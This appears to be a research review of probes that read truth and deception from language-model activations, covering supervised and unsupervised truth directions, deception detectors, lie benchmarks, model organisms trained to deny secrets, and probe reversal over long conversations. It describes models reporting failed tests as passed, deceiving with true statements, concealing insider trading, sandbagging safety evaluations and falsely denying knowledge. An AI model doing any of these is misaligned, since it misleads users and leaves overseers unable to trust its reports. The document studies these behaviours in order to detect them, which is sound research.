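Researchers then test the probe on statements it wasn't trained on. Poulis and colleagues trained on 1,116 statements like "The city of Paris is in France" and tested on another 478. A common measure of success is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. A perfect probe gets 1, guessing gets 0.5, and a probe that ranks every false statement above every true one gets 0. A high score on more statements about cities is only weak evidence that a probe will work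 on anything else.

### Looking for truth without labels

People can label only statements whose truth they know, and a probe trained on their labels may learn to predict what people believe. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to avoid both problems by using a logical property of truth instead of labels. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search, takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and pairs it with the answers "Yes" and "No", exactly one of which is true.

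The method records an activation for each answer. It subtracts the average "Yes" activation from the first and the average "No" activation from the second, so that the word itself no longer separates them. A probe turns the two results into p⁺, the probability that "Yes" is true, and p⁻, the probability that "No" is true. Training then looks for the direction with the lowest average loss over all the questions:

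loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe could achieve that by always giving 0.5, so the second term penalises the probe unless at least one probability is close to zero.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
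| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

The top two rows have the same loss but opposite answers about cats. So although the method can separate true answers from false ones, the loss doesn't show which group is true. Burns and colleagues reported the accuracy of whichever labelling did better.

Averaged over five models and ten datasets, the method answered 71.2% of questions correctly. The models' own answers, adjusted for a bias towards one option, were right 67.2% of the time, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. Burns and colleagues tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions. UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the method's accuracy on that model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This suggests that the activations still separated right answers from wrong ones even when the model's answers became less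 reliable. Most of the other models weren't misled, so the evidence comes mainly from UnifiedQA.

A probe trained with this method can reach an equally low loss by finding a property other than truth. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that "most people in the West believe this," like truth, tends to hold for one answer and not the other. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) makes a similar argument.

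### The negation failure

In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell went back to labelled data. They trained small neural networks to classify statements such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly" as true or false from a model's activations, and got high accuracy. Their paper's title claims that a language model's internal state "knows when it's lying". The experiment couldn't establish that, because a model isn't lying when it processes a false statement that a researcher typed.

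Later that year, Levinstein and Herrmann tested this method and the one by Burns and colleagues in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), and found that neither generalised even in very basic ways. Azaria and Mitchell's statements contained no negations. When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences like "Penguins cannot fly" to a dataset of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even though the probes had trained on some other negated sentences. The probes often failed to reverse their output when a sentence was negated, as a probe for belief should.

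Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark responded, also in 2023, with new datasets of simple, unambiguous statements, including negated ones and pairs joined by "and". They found truth directions that carried over to other topics and sentence structures, as Poulis and colleagues report. Marks and Tegmark also asked the model whether a statement was true, shifted its activations along the candidate direction, and measured how the probabilities of "True" and "False" changed. The changes are evidence that the model uses the direction to answer such questions, though the direction may represent which answer to give rather than whether the statement is true. Marks and Tegmark also found that the direction for affirmative statements about cities differed from the direction for negated ones. One explanation they considered was that the model has no unified representation of truth.

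In 2024 Bürger and colleagues explained these results with two directions, one for truth in general and one that depends on polarity, meaning whether the sentence contains "not". Suppose true statements score +1 and false ones −1 along the general direction. Affirmative statements get the same scores along the polarity direction, but negated statements get the opposite ones. Training a probe only on affirmative statements provides no data that distinguishes the two directions, so the probe learns a mixture, with weight a on the general direction and b on the polarity direction. It gives a true affirmative statement a score of a + b and a true negated statement a − b. If b is larger than a, the probe scores false negated statements higher than true ones.

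Poulis and colleagues observed this in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In layers 4 to 10, a probe trained on affirmative statements about cities had an AUROC of about 0 on the negated ones. By the middle layers, the general direction had become dominant, and probes trained the same way worked on both affirmative and negated statements. The mixture that Bürger and colleagues found in the single layer they studied seems to be one stage in the model's processing.

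### One truth direction or many?

Negation is no longer the main problem for truth probes, but Poulis and colleagues found other limits in four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They trained a probe on statements that compare two cities, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille", and then tested it on lists of five. Its AUROC was 0.57, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on the longer lists. They didn't check whether the models could answer such questions, so some of the errors may have occurred because the models often didn't know the answer.

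The wording of the prompt mattered too. For simple facts about cities, asking "Is the following correct?" before the statement produced a truth direction almost at right angles to the one found without the question. Changing the prompt also helped some probes generalize. A probe trained on sums with two operations worked poorly on facts about cities when the model only read the statements, but reached an average AUROC of 0.96 when the prompt asked the model to judge them. Perhaps models don't always work out whether a sentence is true unless the prompt calls for it.

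In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested a much larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, on five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes trained on any one of these worked well on the other four. They also generalized to some established honesty tests, but on two new datasets they were close to chance, with an AUROC of about 0.55.

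One of these was about sycophancy. The researchers asked the model science and mathematics questions, then repeated them with a note from a user who claimed expertise and preferred another answer. When the model switched to the user's answer, they counted this as a lie. Some of these labels may be wrong, because a model that defers to someone with a doctorate in mathematics may have changed its mind.

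In the other dataset, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so Ying and colleagues counted true statements as lies. A probe that tracked literal truth would have ranked these examples backwards and scored close to 0, while one that tracked the user's expectations would have scored close to 1. A score near 0.5 means the old direction hardly separated true statements from false ones under this instruction.

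Yet when Ying and colleagues trained a single probe on all their datasets together, it worked well on all of them. They conclude that models have some truth directions that work in every domain, some that work in only one, and others in between. On this view, a probe trained on one domain picks up a mixture of these directions, so it may fail in other domains even though a general direction exists.

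Their measurements also show that the angle between two directions can mislead. They compared probes a and b with this formula, in which Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations:

similarity = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa × bᵀΣb)

This is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. It predicted almost perfectly how well a probe would work on a new dataset (R² = 0.98), while ordinary cosine similarity did much worse (R² = 0.56). The activations had 8,192 dimensions but varied mainly along fewer than 100 of them, so two probes can point in very different directions and still rank statements alike if they differ mostly in dimensions where the activations barely vary. The right angles that Poulis and colleagues found are therefore weaker evidence of separate truth representations than the drop in accuracy when they moved probes from one kind of prompt to the other.

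### Four standards for belief

Even a probe that always separated true statements from false ones might not be detecting a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein propose that researchers call a representation belief-like only if it meets four standards, each to some degree.

**Accuracy** requires the representation to be mostly right about things the model should know, because true beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model performs well. Researchers can test this only on settled questions, which rules out claims like "humans have free will", even though they might want to know the model's view on them. On settled questions, truth also tends to coincide with other properties, such as being easy to verify online.

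**Coherence** requires a representation to mark related statements consistently. If it marks "the cup is to the right of the dog" as true, it should also mark "the dog is to the left of the cup" as true and the negation as false. Researchers can test this without knowing the facts. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but exactly one of the two should be marked as true. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, ran a test of this kind on 16 models. They applied the method of Burns and colleagues to pairs of harmful and harmless statements, some of which differed only by the word "not", and then replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". The scores got worse in models that had separated the pairs consistently, as expected if the probe had responded to the meaning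 of "not". But people also approve of the harmless statements and not the harmful ones, so the probe may have detected approval instead of belief.

**Uniformity** requires the same decoding method to work across subjects, so a probe developed on cities should also work on job candidates. The joint probe of Ying and colleagues meets this standard for the domains in its training data, but this doesn't show that the model has a single representation of truth. Suppose that true statements score +1 and false ones −1 on one axis for geography, and on a different axis for ethics. The direction (1, 1) then classifies both kinds correctly, although the model never combines the two axes. Ying and colleagues suggest that their general direction may be a combination of narrower ones.

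**Use** requires the model to rely on the representation as it would on a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model advising someone who is going out in the rain and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If a researcher shifts the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, it should recommend the newspaper. This standard is hard to test beyond such simple cases because what a believer does also depends on its goals. An honest adviser and a dishonest one would use the same belief about umbrellas in opposite ways. So far, the general direction does poorly on this standard. When Ying and colleagues added truth directions to the activations of a smaller Llama model, most of the narrow directions slightly increased its preference for correct answers to factual questions, while the general one slightly reduced it.

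Belief doesn't seem to require uniformity. A person could store beliefs about faces and beliefs about arithmetic differently, and both would still be beliefs if they guided what the person said and did. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that a model might track truth piecemeal, and describe uniformity as a practical requirement that depends on the methods available. If researchers had a theory of where a model stores each kind of belief, a method that read different layers for different subjects could count as uniform.

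For safety researchers, uniformity is still the important requirement in practice. They need a belief detector for questions where nobody knows what the model believes, and nobody can train a probe on those questions. Unless the model represents belief the same way across subjects, a probe's success on statements about cities gives little reason to trust it on whether the model believes its own code is safe.

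### Propositions and attitudes

Chalmers's proposal for propositional interpretability helps show what a truth probe leaves out. He wants researchers to explain AI systems in terms of propositional attitudes. These are attitudes such as believing, wanting or supposing, and a proposition is what is believed, wanted or supposed, such as that the backup succeeded. A model can have different attitudes to the same proposition. Chalmers's long-term aim is a "thought log", a running record of a system's attitudes and the propositions they are about.

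A truth probe supplies a small part of such a log. A researcher provides a sentence, and the probe returns a score that may reflect whether the model believes it. The probe doesn't show which propositions the model is considering on its own or trying to make true. A liar asserts a proposition while disbelieving it, so a detector that measures only the disbelief or only the assertion can't identify lies by itself.

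### What counts as a lie

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) defines a lie as a false statement that the model believes is false in the context where it makes the statement. This definition doesn't require an intent to deceive, though everyday usage usually does. Liars' Bench (Kretschmar et al., 2025), a collection of test cases for lie detectors, defines a model's belief as whatever the model consistently asserts when it has no reason to lie. The two definitions can give different results for a model that normally says one thing but has come to accept another during the current conversation.

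Deceiving someone means leading them into a false belief on purpose, which doesn't require saying anything false. The table compares some cases that a detector has to tell apart.

| Case | Does the model believe the statement is false? | Does it present the statement as true? | Is it a lie? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It repeats a misconception that it shares | No | Yes | No |
| It writes a mistaken remark for a character in a novel | Yes | No | No |
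| It plays a flat-earther at the user's request | Yes | No | No |
| It reports that failed tests passed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Asked whether the tests passed, it answers only that it ran them all | No | Yes | No, but it deceives |

The last case is a problem for any detector of falsehood, because the statement is true and the model treats it as true. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, tested three open models and found that some could reliably deceive this way.

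Role play is less clear-cut than it looks in the table. Cooney and colleagues note that a model told to play a character might sincerely adopt the character's false beliefs, which would make its false statements errors rather than pretence. A probe could then reasonably track either what the character believes or what is true. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight published probes on 8,916 responses from three models playing people with false beliefs, such as conspiracy theorists. Many of the probes couldn't reliably pick out the falsehoods, especially when the true and false answers came from the same character. A probe that works only when those answers come from different characters may be detecting the character rather than the falsehood.

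### Deception as a subject and as an activity

A model can represent deception without deceiving anyone, as when it warns a user about a scam or writes a spy novel. It may also deceive in a conversation that never touches on deception, for example by falsely telling a gardener that a plant is safe for cats. In Chalmers's terms, deception is part of the proposition in the scam warning, while in the gardening case it lies in how the model's beliefs relate to its assertions.

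Labels on features often don't distinguish deception by the model from deception as a topic. Automatic labelling relies on the texts that activate a feature most strongly, so a feature labelled "deception" may only respond to texts about deception. *The Secret Agenda* (2025) reports that using features with such labels failed to prevent clear cases of strategic lying. The paper suggests that the labels may be poor, or that strategic deception may be spread across computations that no single feature captures. Another possibility is that the labels were correct but described deception as a topic, not lying by the model.

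Researchers can test whether a probe detects dishonesty or just the subject of deception by using honest and dishonest answers on subjects that do and don't involve deception. A probe that detects dishonesty should flag dishonest advice about a plant but not an honest warning about a scam.

### How well deception probes work

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, a safety research organisation, published the best-known deception probe in 2025. They gave Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct an instruction either to be honest or to deceive, followed by an unfinished factual statement, and trained a linear probe to tell from the activations which instruction the model had received. To score a new response, they averaged the probe's scores over all the response's tokens. They set the threshold to flag about 1% of ordinary, harmless responses.

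*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the main tests, in which the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on safety evaluations. These tests are demanding because they look nothing like the training data. However, the two instructions used in the training data differ in whether they mention deceiving, so the probe could partly be responding to the topic of deception rather than to the act of deceiving.

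Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that the probe caught 96% of deceptive responses on a set of role-playing scenarios. When Cooney and colleagues repeated the work, they found that the released code had set the threshold using the scores of individual tokens instead of whole responses. After they corrected this, the probe caught 73.2%.

Later studies found that such probes depend heavily on their training data. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, reports AUROCs above 0.96 on clean benchmarks but large drops when the style of the text changed. Adding varied styles to the training data brought the average back to about 0.98, even on styles the probe had not seen, so the activations must have carried a usable signal all along. Varying the situations in which models lie has helped less. When Cooney and colleagues trained the Apollo probe on a more varied set of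 instructions, its median balanced accuracy across their models went from 0.84 to 0.81. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies that a detector flags and the share of honest answers that it passes, so guessing gives 0.5.)

Liars' Bench contains 72,863 lies and honest answers that four open models produced. On most of its seven datasets, probes trained on pairs of honest and deceptive instructions had a balanced accuracy near chance. In the hardest dataset, the model claims not to know the answer to a hazardous question that it has answered correctly elsewhere. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of the benchmark's probes had an AUROC of 0.12 on this dataset, so it usually gave honest answers higher deception scores than lies.

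Al Zami and colleagues also found that the dataset can make a poor detector look good. Of the 139 lies by Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, 125 were denials of knowledge. A detector that ignored the activations and only checked whether a reply denied knowledge would reach an AUROC of 0.916. They therefore picked out the replies that were exactly "I do not know the answer." For this model, 78 of them were lies and 112 were honest. On these replies, their main directions for deceptive characters did no better than random directions.

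They then tried to find out what the model knew. An AI assistant wrote 60 questions that the model could certainly answer and 60 that nobody could, such as ones about private details of real places. The researchers followed every question with the same scripted denial. They subtracted the average activation for the unanswerable questions from the average for the answerable ones to get a "knowledge direction". This direction separated lies from identically worded honest denials in two models and narrowly in a third, but it failed in the fourth.

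The knowledge direction provides evidence only of what the model knows, so detecting a lie also requires checking that the output denies it. This design is promising because it doesn't assume that models have a special state for lying, but it isn't yet accurate enough for practical use. With thresholds set to flag only 1% of the honest answers in each dataset, none of the six detectors tested caught even half of the lies on any model.

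### Finding real lies

All these results depend on examples that researchers know to be lies, which are hard to get. Researchers usually get them by telling the model to lie. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), for instance, counts a reply as a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise gets right. Its correct answers at other times show that it has the knowledge. But safety researchers worry about lies that nobody requested, and a model that follows an instruction to give false answers may be closer to acting than to lying.

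Even the answer keys can be wrong, so a model that gives the right answer may be labelled as lying. Kretschmar and colleagues built part of Liars' Bench from a set of hazardous questions. Cooney and colleagues checked those questions and estimated that roughly a third may have faulty answers. In one of the datasets based on them, an AI reviewer disagreed with the answer key on 34% of the examples labelled as lies.

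The alternative is to train a model to have a secret and then deny it. Researchers call these models "model organisms", after the animals biologists study in laboratories. It is hard to show that such a model believes what it denies. A model trained to say that the sky is green might believe it, or might produce the sentence without any belief about the sky. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of openly available model organisms and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs in question.

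They therefore trained 13 of their own from two versions of Qwen, and kept only responses in which the model's written reasoning showed the belief. One kind of organism acts on the belief that the user is a woman but denies knowing the user's gender. When a user asks it to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it uses the feminine form of the verb. The researchers tested these organisms on new tasks where gender mattered only indirectly. Organisms trained from the older version of Qwen applied the belief in 60% of cases, and those trained from the newer one in 78%. The researchers don't expect 100%, because a reasonable answer doesn't always depend on the user's gender.

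Probes did much worse on these organisms than on models that had been told to lie. The median balanced accuracy of the Apollo probe fell from 0.85 to 0.52. A new probe, which reads the activation at the model's answer to the question "Did you lie?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65. The Apollo probe's AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so the probe still tended to score lies higher than honest answers. But a threshold set on ordinary text no longer separated the two well.

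Cooney and colleagues tested whether training had caused the drop by putting the secret about gender in the prompt of a model without that training. The Apollo probe was again at chance, so it seems to fail on this type of lie whether the secret comes from training or from the prompt. The new probe reached 0.85, which suggests that the training caused its failure on the trained model.

Cooney and colleagues tested lie detectors on 31 open models with between 2 billion and a trillion parameters, and every detector tended to work better on more capable models. The models had been told to lie, so it is unknown whether the result holds for lies that arise in training. This is hard to find out because researchers can test a detector only on lies they have already identified, and identifying them requires another way to establish what the model believes.

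## Do representations keep their meaning over a conversation?

Researchers usually train and test truth probes on isolated statements or short exchanges. A deployed model may be a hundred messages into a conversation, and its user may have got it to play a role or agree with something false. If a probe's direction has a fixed meaning, a high score should mean the same thing at the hundredth message as at the first. Lampinen and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in January 2026 by scoring the same questions at successive points in a conversation, and found that the scores reversed on some questions.

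### The margin score

The team worked mainly with Gemma 3 27B and used yes/no questions. A language model wrote the questions and rewrote each one so that the opposite answer became true, and the researchers checked the results by hand. Without these reversed versions, a probe could do well just by detecting the word "Yes". Some questions were generic, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" or "Are you a large language model?" Others were about the topic of a particular conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?", which asks about subjective experience.

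The researchers gave Gemma each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and recorded the activation at the answer token. This showed them how the model represents even the answer it would not have chosen. They then trained a logistic regression on generic questions to separate factual answers from non-factual ones, and held out a tenth of the questions for testing.

They summarise the results with a margin. If φ(q, a) is the probe's score for answer a to question q, a⁺ is the factual answer and a⁻ the non-factual one, then

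margin = sum over all questions of [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

Suppose the probe gives the factual answer to a question about chakras a score of +2 before a conversation and gives the wrong answer −2. The question contributes 2 − (−2) = 4 to the margin. If the scores after the conversation are −1 and +1, the question contributes −1 − 1 = −2, which means the probe ranks the wrong answer higher.

The margin doesn't change when both answers' scores shift by the same amount. If both scores had fallen by 3, to −1 and −5, the contribution would still be 4, although a probe with its cut-off at zero would classify both answers as non-factual. The margin is also a total, so it can be negative even if some questions haven't reversed.

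### Opposite day

The simplest experiment used a scripted conversation of three exchanges. In the first, the user announces that it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. In the other two, the user asks questions and gets false answers, such as that the Earth is larger than the Sun. The gap between factual and non-factual answers to the held-out questions shrank after the announcement and reversed after the two example answers. A direction for ethical and unethical answers reversed in the same way. Lampinen and colleagues also saw both reversals, with more noise, in Qwen3 14B.

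The probe had probably learned which answer was appropriate to give. Developers train models to answer factually, so in ordinary exchanges the appropriate answer is also the true one. The researchers therefore trained a new probe on generic questions both with and without the opposite-day script. To fit both sets, the new probe had to separate true answers from false ones whether or not the user had asked for inverted answers.

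### Consciousness and chakras

They then tried this more robust direction on two longer conversations. In one, taken from an earlier paper, a person talks with a model about whether it is conscious. In the other, the model describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends by calling itself a god. The researchers inserted both scripts into Gemma's context as though Gemma had produced them.

The margin for generic questions stayed roughly the same, but the margin for questions about the conversation's topic became negative in both cases, even though the new direction had still worked on opposite day. Gemma's answers also changed, as the table of its accuracy shows.

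| Questions | No conversation | Opposite day | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

The consciousness result depends on a disputable answer key, which treats a model's denial that it has experiences as factual. The chakras conversation gives cleaner evidence because fewer people would dispute the answers. The table also shows that a conversation can affect questions outside its topic. Accuracy about the model's own identity fell by more than a quarter after the script in which it claims to be a god.

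The margin reversed in much the same way when the researchers repeated the user's side of the consciousness conversation and let Gemma write its own replies instead of giving it someone else's. The reversal also appeared in nearly every layer from around layers 24 to 26 onward, where the probe could first separate facts from falsehoods. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma showed a somewhat weaker effect. The 4-billion-parameter Gemma showed hardly any, perhaps because it makes less use of a long context.

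Contrast-Consistent Search, which looks for a truth direction without using labels, did no better. The researchers ran it 100 times and kept the 70 directions that classified at least 90% of the generic questions correctly with no preceding conversation. After a conversation, these directions often scored at or below chance on questions about the conversation's topic, and they frequently failed on generic questions too.

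Variations on the experiment help show what drives the change. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the margin swung back and forth as each took its turn. In another variation, the researchers ended the chakras conversation with an added exchange in which the user asks the model to review its replies and the model criticises them. The margin for chakra questions recovered substantially but didn't become positive again. The margin for generic questions fell, although Gemma still answered 94.8% of them correctly.

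In the last variation, the model wrote stories at a user's request. A story about a civilisation inside the Sun barely changed the margin. One about a conscious language model also named Gemma changed it more, but far less than the conversations had. False claims in the context are therefore not enough to cause a reversal. Whether the model has asserted them in its own voice seems to matter, although the stories and conversations also differed in subject and wording.

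Lampinen and colleagues also tried steering Gemma with a different direction, read just before the answer, that predicts whether the answer will be "Yes". Adding it pushed Gemma towards "Yes" when there was no prior conversation and after the consciousness conversation, but towards "No" after the chakras conversation. This is direct evidence that the effect of adding a vector can reverse within one conversation. It doesn't show what the directions at the answer token do, because the two positions play different parts in the computation.

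### Three explanations of a reversed score

One explanation is that the direction represented "factual" at the start of the conversation and something else by the end, as the word "bank" can change meaning from one paragraph to the next. The simplest version of this explanation predicts that every question should reverse, but generic questions didn't. A defender could reply that the direction's meaning also depends on the topic, but they would then need a rule for which topics change, because without one the explanation would fit any result.

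Another possibility is that the direction still represents "factual", but Gemma now classifies the claims about chakras as facts. This would explain why the change was selective, since accepting claims about chakras doesn't usually change one's views on unrelated matters such as sound in a vacuum.

Lampinen and colleagues prefer a version of this in which the model is playing a role, and they doubt that its beliefs have changed in any deeper sense. The scripted argument supports them, because a sincere change of mind would be unlikely to reverse with every message. But while Gemma plays a guru, it might compute only what the guru takes to be true, or it might also compute what is actually true. If it computes both and the direction matches the guru's beliefs, then the direction represented "true according to the current speaker" all along, and the researchers' label was incomplete.

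That would be an example of the remaining explanation, that the direction never represented factuality, only a property that usually accompanies it. Opposite day ruled out one such property. Others include how probable the answer is, how well it agrees with what the speaker has already said, and how well it complies with the prompt. After the chakras conversation, the false answers probably score higher than the true ones on all three.

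Two tests would distinguish between the explanations. Researchers could score the original direction on short prompts where truth conflicts with a property that usually accompanies it. They could also train a new probe on many such conflicts from other topics and conversations, then apply it after the chakras conversation.

| Explanation | Original direction, short prompts with a conflict | New probe, after the conversation |
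|---|---|---|
| The content changed | Follows truth | Still finds truth |
| The assessment changed | Follows truth | Reverses too |
| The label was wrong | Follows the companion | Finds truth, if the model still represents it |

A new probe that still detected truth would be more informative than one that failed, because a probe can fail from poor training alone.

### Truth and its companions

von Klinski and colleagues have run tests of the first kind on other probes. In one set of prompts, a scoring rule and worked examples reward false answers, so that the false answer becomes the more probable one. In another, the model plays someone with a private false belief, such as that 7 × 6 = 13, but the prompt leaves open whether that person will express it. In the last set, the true answer breaks a formatting rule. The prompt might ask for 7 + 6 in square brackets and offer "(13)" and "[11]".

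They also adapted one published probe to chats by retraining it on true and false statements placed in the model's own turn, which makes it fairly similar to Lampinen's. On Llama 3.3 70B, the adapted probe had an AUROC of 1.000 when truth conflicted with probability and 0.791 when it conflicted with the character's belief. When truth conflicted with the formatting rule, the AUROC was 0.105, so the probe usually ranked the false answer higher. Such a probe looks like a truth detector only when true answers also follow instructions. This supports the "wrong label" explanation for this type of probe, though nobody has shown that Lampinen's direction has the same flaw.

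They then trained a new probe with added examples in which the model is told to answer every question incorrectly. It was perfect on all three conflicts, which is unsurprising because they had designed its training data to separate truth from the properties that usually accompany it. Its performance on role play was more impressive. Many of the older probes had failed when the same character gave both true and false answers, but this one separated them with an AUROC of 0.976, and it stayed above 0.9 on Gemma 3 27B. This means that while these models play a role, their activations still distinguish what the ordinary assistant would call true.

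This is puzzling because an order to answer incorrectly is much like opposite day, and Lampinen and colleagues' direction reversed even though they had included opposite day in their training data for the same Gemma model. They read the activation at a bare "Yes" or "No" after a long script, whereas von Klinski and colleagues read it at the end of a full sentence in a single exchange. Either difference could matter. A good next experiment would be to run the newer probe on the chakras conversation. If it worked there, that would be evidence against the simple version of the "changed assessment" explanation.

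### Playing Darwin

Role play doesn't always move a truth probe much. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play 15 characters from the past, including Charles Darwin. They compared falsehoods the character would have believed, such as that the luminiferous aether transmits light, with falsehoods on similar topics that the character would have rejected. A prompt alone made Llama 3.3 70B identify as the character every time. The character's false beliefs scored slightly higher on the probe than the other falsehoods, but still on the false side.

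Training had more varied effects. The researchers scored statements on a scale where the average false statement is 0 and the average true one is 1. Fine-tuning the model on a character's answers raised the score of that character's false beliefs by only 0.05. The researchers also studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly much more generally. This training raised the scores of falsehoods that denied or excused historical atrocities by 0.28.

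Sturgeon and colleagues also tested whether each model would stand by a false claim when challenged with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." The model trained on a character's answers stood by the claim 14% of the time, and the misaligned model 56%. When a later question depended on the false claim, the first model reasoned from it 35% of the time and the second 82%. Together with the probe scores, these results suggest that a model can speak as Darwin without treating Darwin's errors as facts, but that some kinds of training do change what it treats as fact.

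One exception was a more intensive method of character training, which made Llama defend the character's false beliefs 62% of the time but raised their truth scores by only 0.12. A model can therefore persistently defend a claim without a matching change in the claim's truth score.

These results don't refute Lampinen's. The main measurements concerned statements in the user's message, so the model was reading a claim rather than making it, although the researchers report that moving the statements into the model's own turn made no significant difference. Their prompts also introduced the role in one step, while the chakras script has the model commit itself repeatedly. The challenge and follow-up questions would still be useful after that script. Gemma should defend its claims about chakras and reason from them if its assessment had changed, but give them up easily if it was only playing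 along.

### Following an answer from turn to turn

Correct answers also tend to be the ones that a model keeps giving. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) trained a probe on models' first answers to trivia questions and then applied it, unchanged, to their next answers. Qwen2.5-7B repeated 81 wrong answers when asked to answer again. On questions outside the probe's training data, the scores of such repeated mistakes rose by an average of 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though the answers were still wrong.

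Tran concludes that the probe's score tracks whether an answer persists, not whether it is true. That may be too strong, because the score also rose when the model switched from a wrong answer to the right one and fell when it switched from right to wrong. A mixture of truth and repetition would fit the data better. The finding held on new questions for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B but not for four other models.

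The same experiment gives some reason to doubt that a model has a single assessment of its answer, because four measures did not move together, as they should have if they all measured one underlying belief. When the user merely asked Qwen2.5-7B to answer again, its stated confidence fell by 0.10 on average, while the probability of its answer rose by 0.14 and the probe's score by 0.15. Its estimate of whether the answer was true, which the researcher asked for directly, hardly changed.

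Tran also separated what a user asserts from the pressure the user applies. Across 200 questions, the model corrected 57 mistakes when the user named the right answer without saying the model was wrong, and none when the user just asked again. When the user named a wrong answer, the model changed 77 correct answers to wrong ones. When the user said "I think that's wrong" without giving an alternative, it changed 71 correct answers to wrong ones and corrected 12 mistakes. The chakras script combines assertion and pressure, because it contains many false assertions and also gives the model a role. A version in which the user makes all the claims and the model only acknowledges them would show how much the role contributes.

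Probes for concepts other than truth can also fail in dialogue. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect single questions that lack the information needed to answer them. They then tested these probes on 423 conversations in which a user reveals the details of a task one message at a time. In three of the four models, the probes from the middle and later layers had AUROCs between 0.20 and 0.55, so their rankings were either near chance or partly reversed. Probes trained on the conversations themselves reached about 0.93.

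The retrained probes may have been picking up vocabulary, since a classifier that saw only the words of the user's messages did equally well. Their recovery therefore doesn't show that the same information had moved to another direction.

### What sparse autoencoders assume about time

Sparse autoencoders face a related problem. In *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025), the argument starts from the training loss, which is a sum of separate terms, one for each position in the text. Shuffling the positions would leave the loss unchanged. In statistical terms, this amounts to assuming that the features at each position are independent draws from the same distribution:

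P(z₁, z₂, …, z_T) ∝ e^(−λR(z₁)) × e^(−λR(z₂)) × … × e^(−λR(z_T))

Here z_t is the list of feature strengths at position t, and R is the sparsity penalty. Training an SAE this way therefore means assuming that the fifth token of a text needs about as many features as the five-hundredth.

Real activations don't behave this way. Lubana and colleagues found that activations in two language models vary along more dimensions as a text goes on. The preceding 500 tokens could account for up to 80% of the variance in an activation. An SAE limited to a fixed number of features will tend to split this richer structure into pieces and assign quite different features to activations that are close together.

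Their alternative splits each activation into two parts:

activation = predictable part + novel part

The method splits each activation into a predictable part, which an attention step computes from earlier activations, and a novel part, and only the novel part has to be sparse. On Gemma 2 2B, the method reconstructed activations about as well as ordinary SAEs. In a sample of 1,000 chats, the predictable part separated the user's text from the assistant's and changed smoothly from token to token, while the SAE features changed abruptly. The researchers used only the first 350 tokens of each chat, which usually covered a single exchange, so the test provides little evidence about long conversations.

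Lampinen and colleagues cite this work when they warn that SAE features may not keep their meaning. But features can depend on one another over time while each keeps a fixed meaning, just as rain today makes rain tomorrow more likely without changing what "rain" means. The new method uses the same dictionary of directions at every position. The study does show that ordinary SAEs are poor at capturing information that changes slowly, such as who is speaking. A reader would need this information to interpret a direction whose meaning depends on the speaker.

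### Structure that survives a change of context

Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) measured stability directly in *How Context Shapes Truth*. They gave four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters statements with and without a relevant passage of text. For each statement, they subtracted the activation for a false completion from the activation for a true one, then measured the angle between the vectors obtained with and without the passage. The two vectors were almost at right angles in the early layers and most closely aligned in the middle ones, but they never pointed in exactly the same direction. Passages that contradicted what the model had learned in training turned the vector further than passages that agreed with it.

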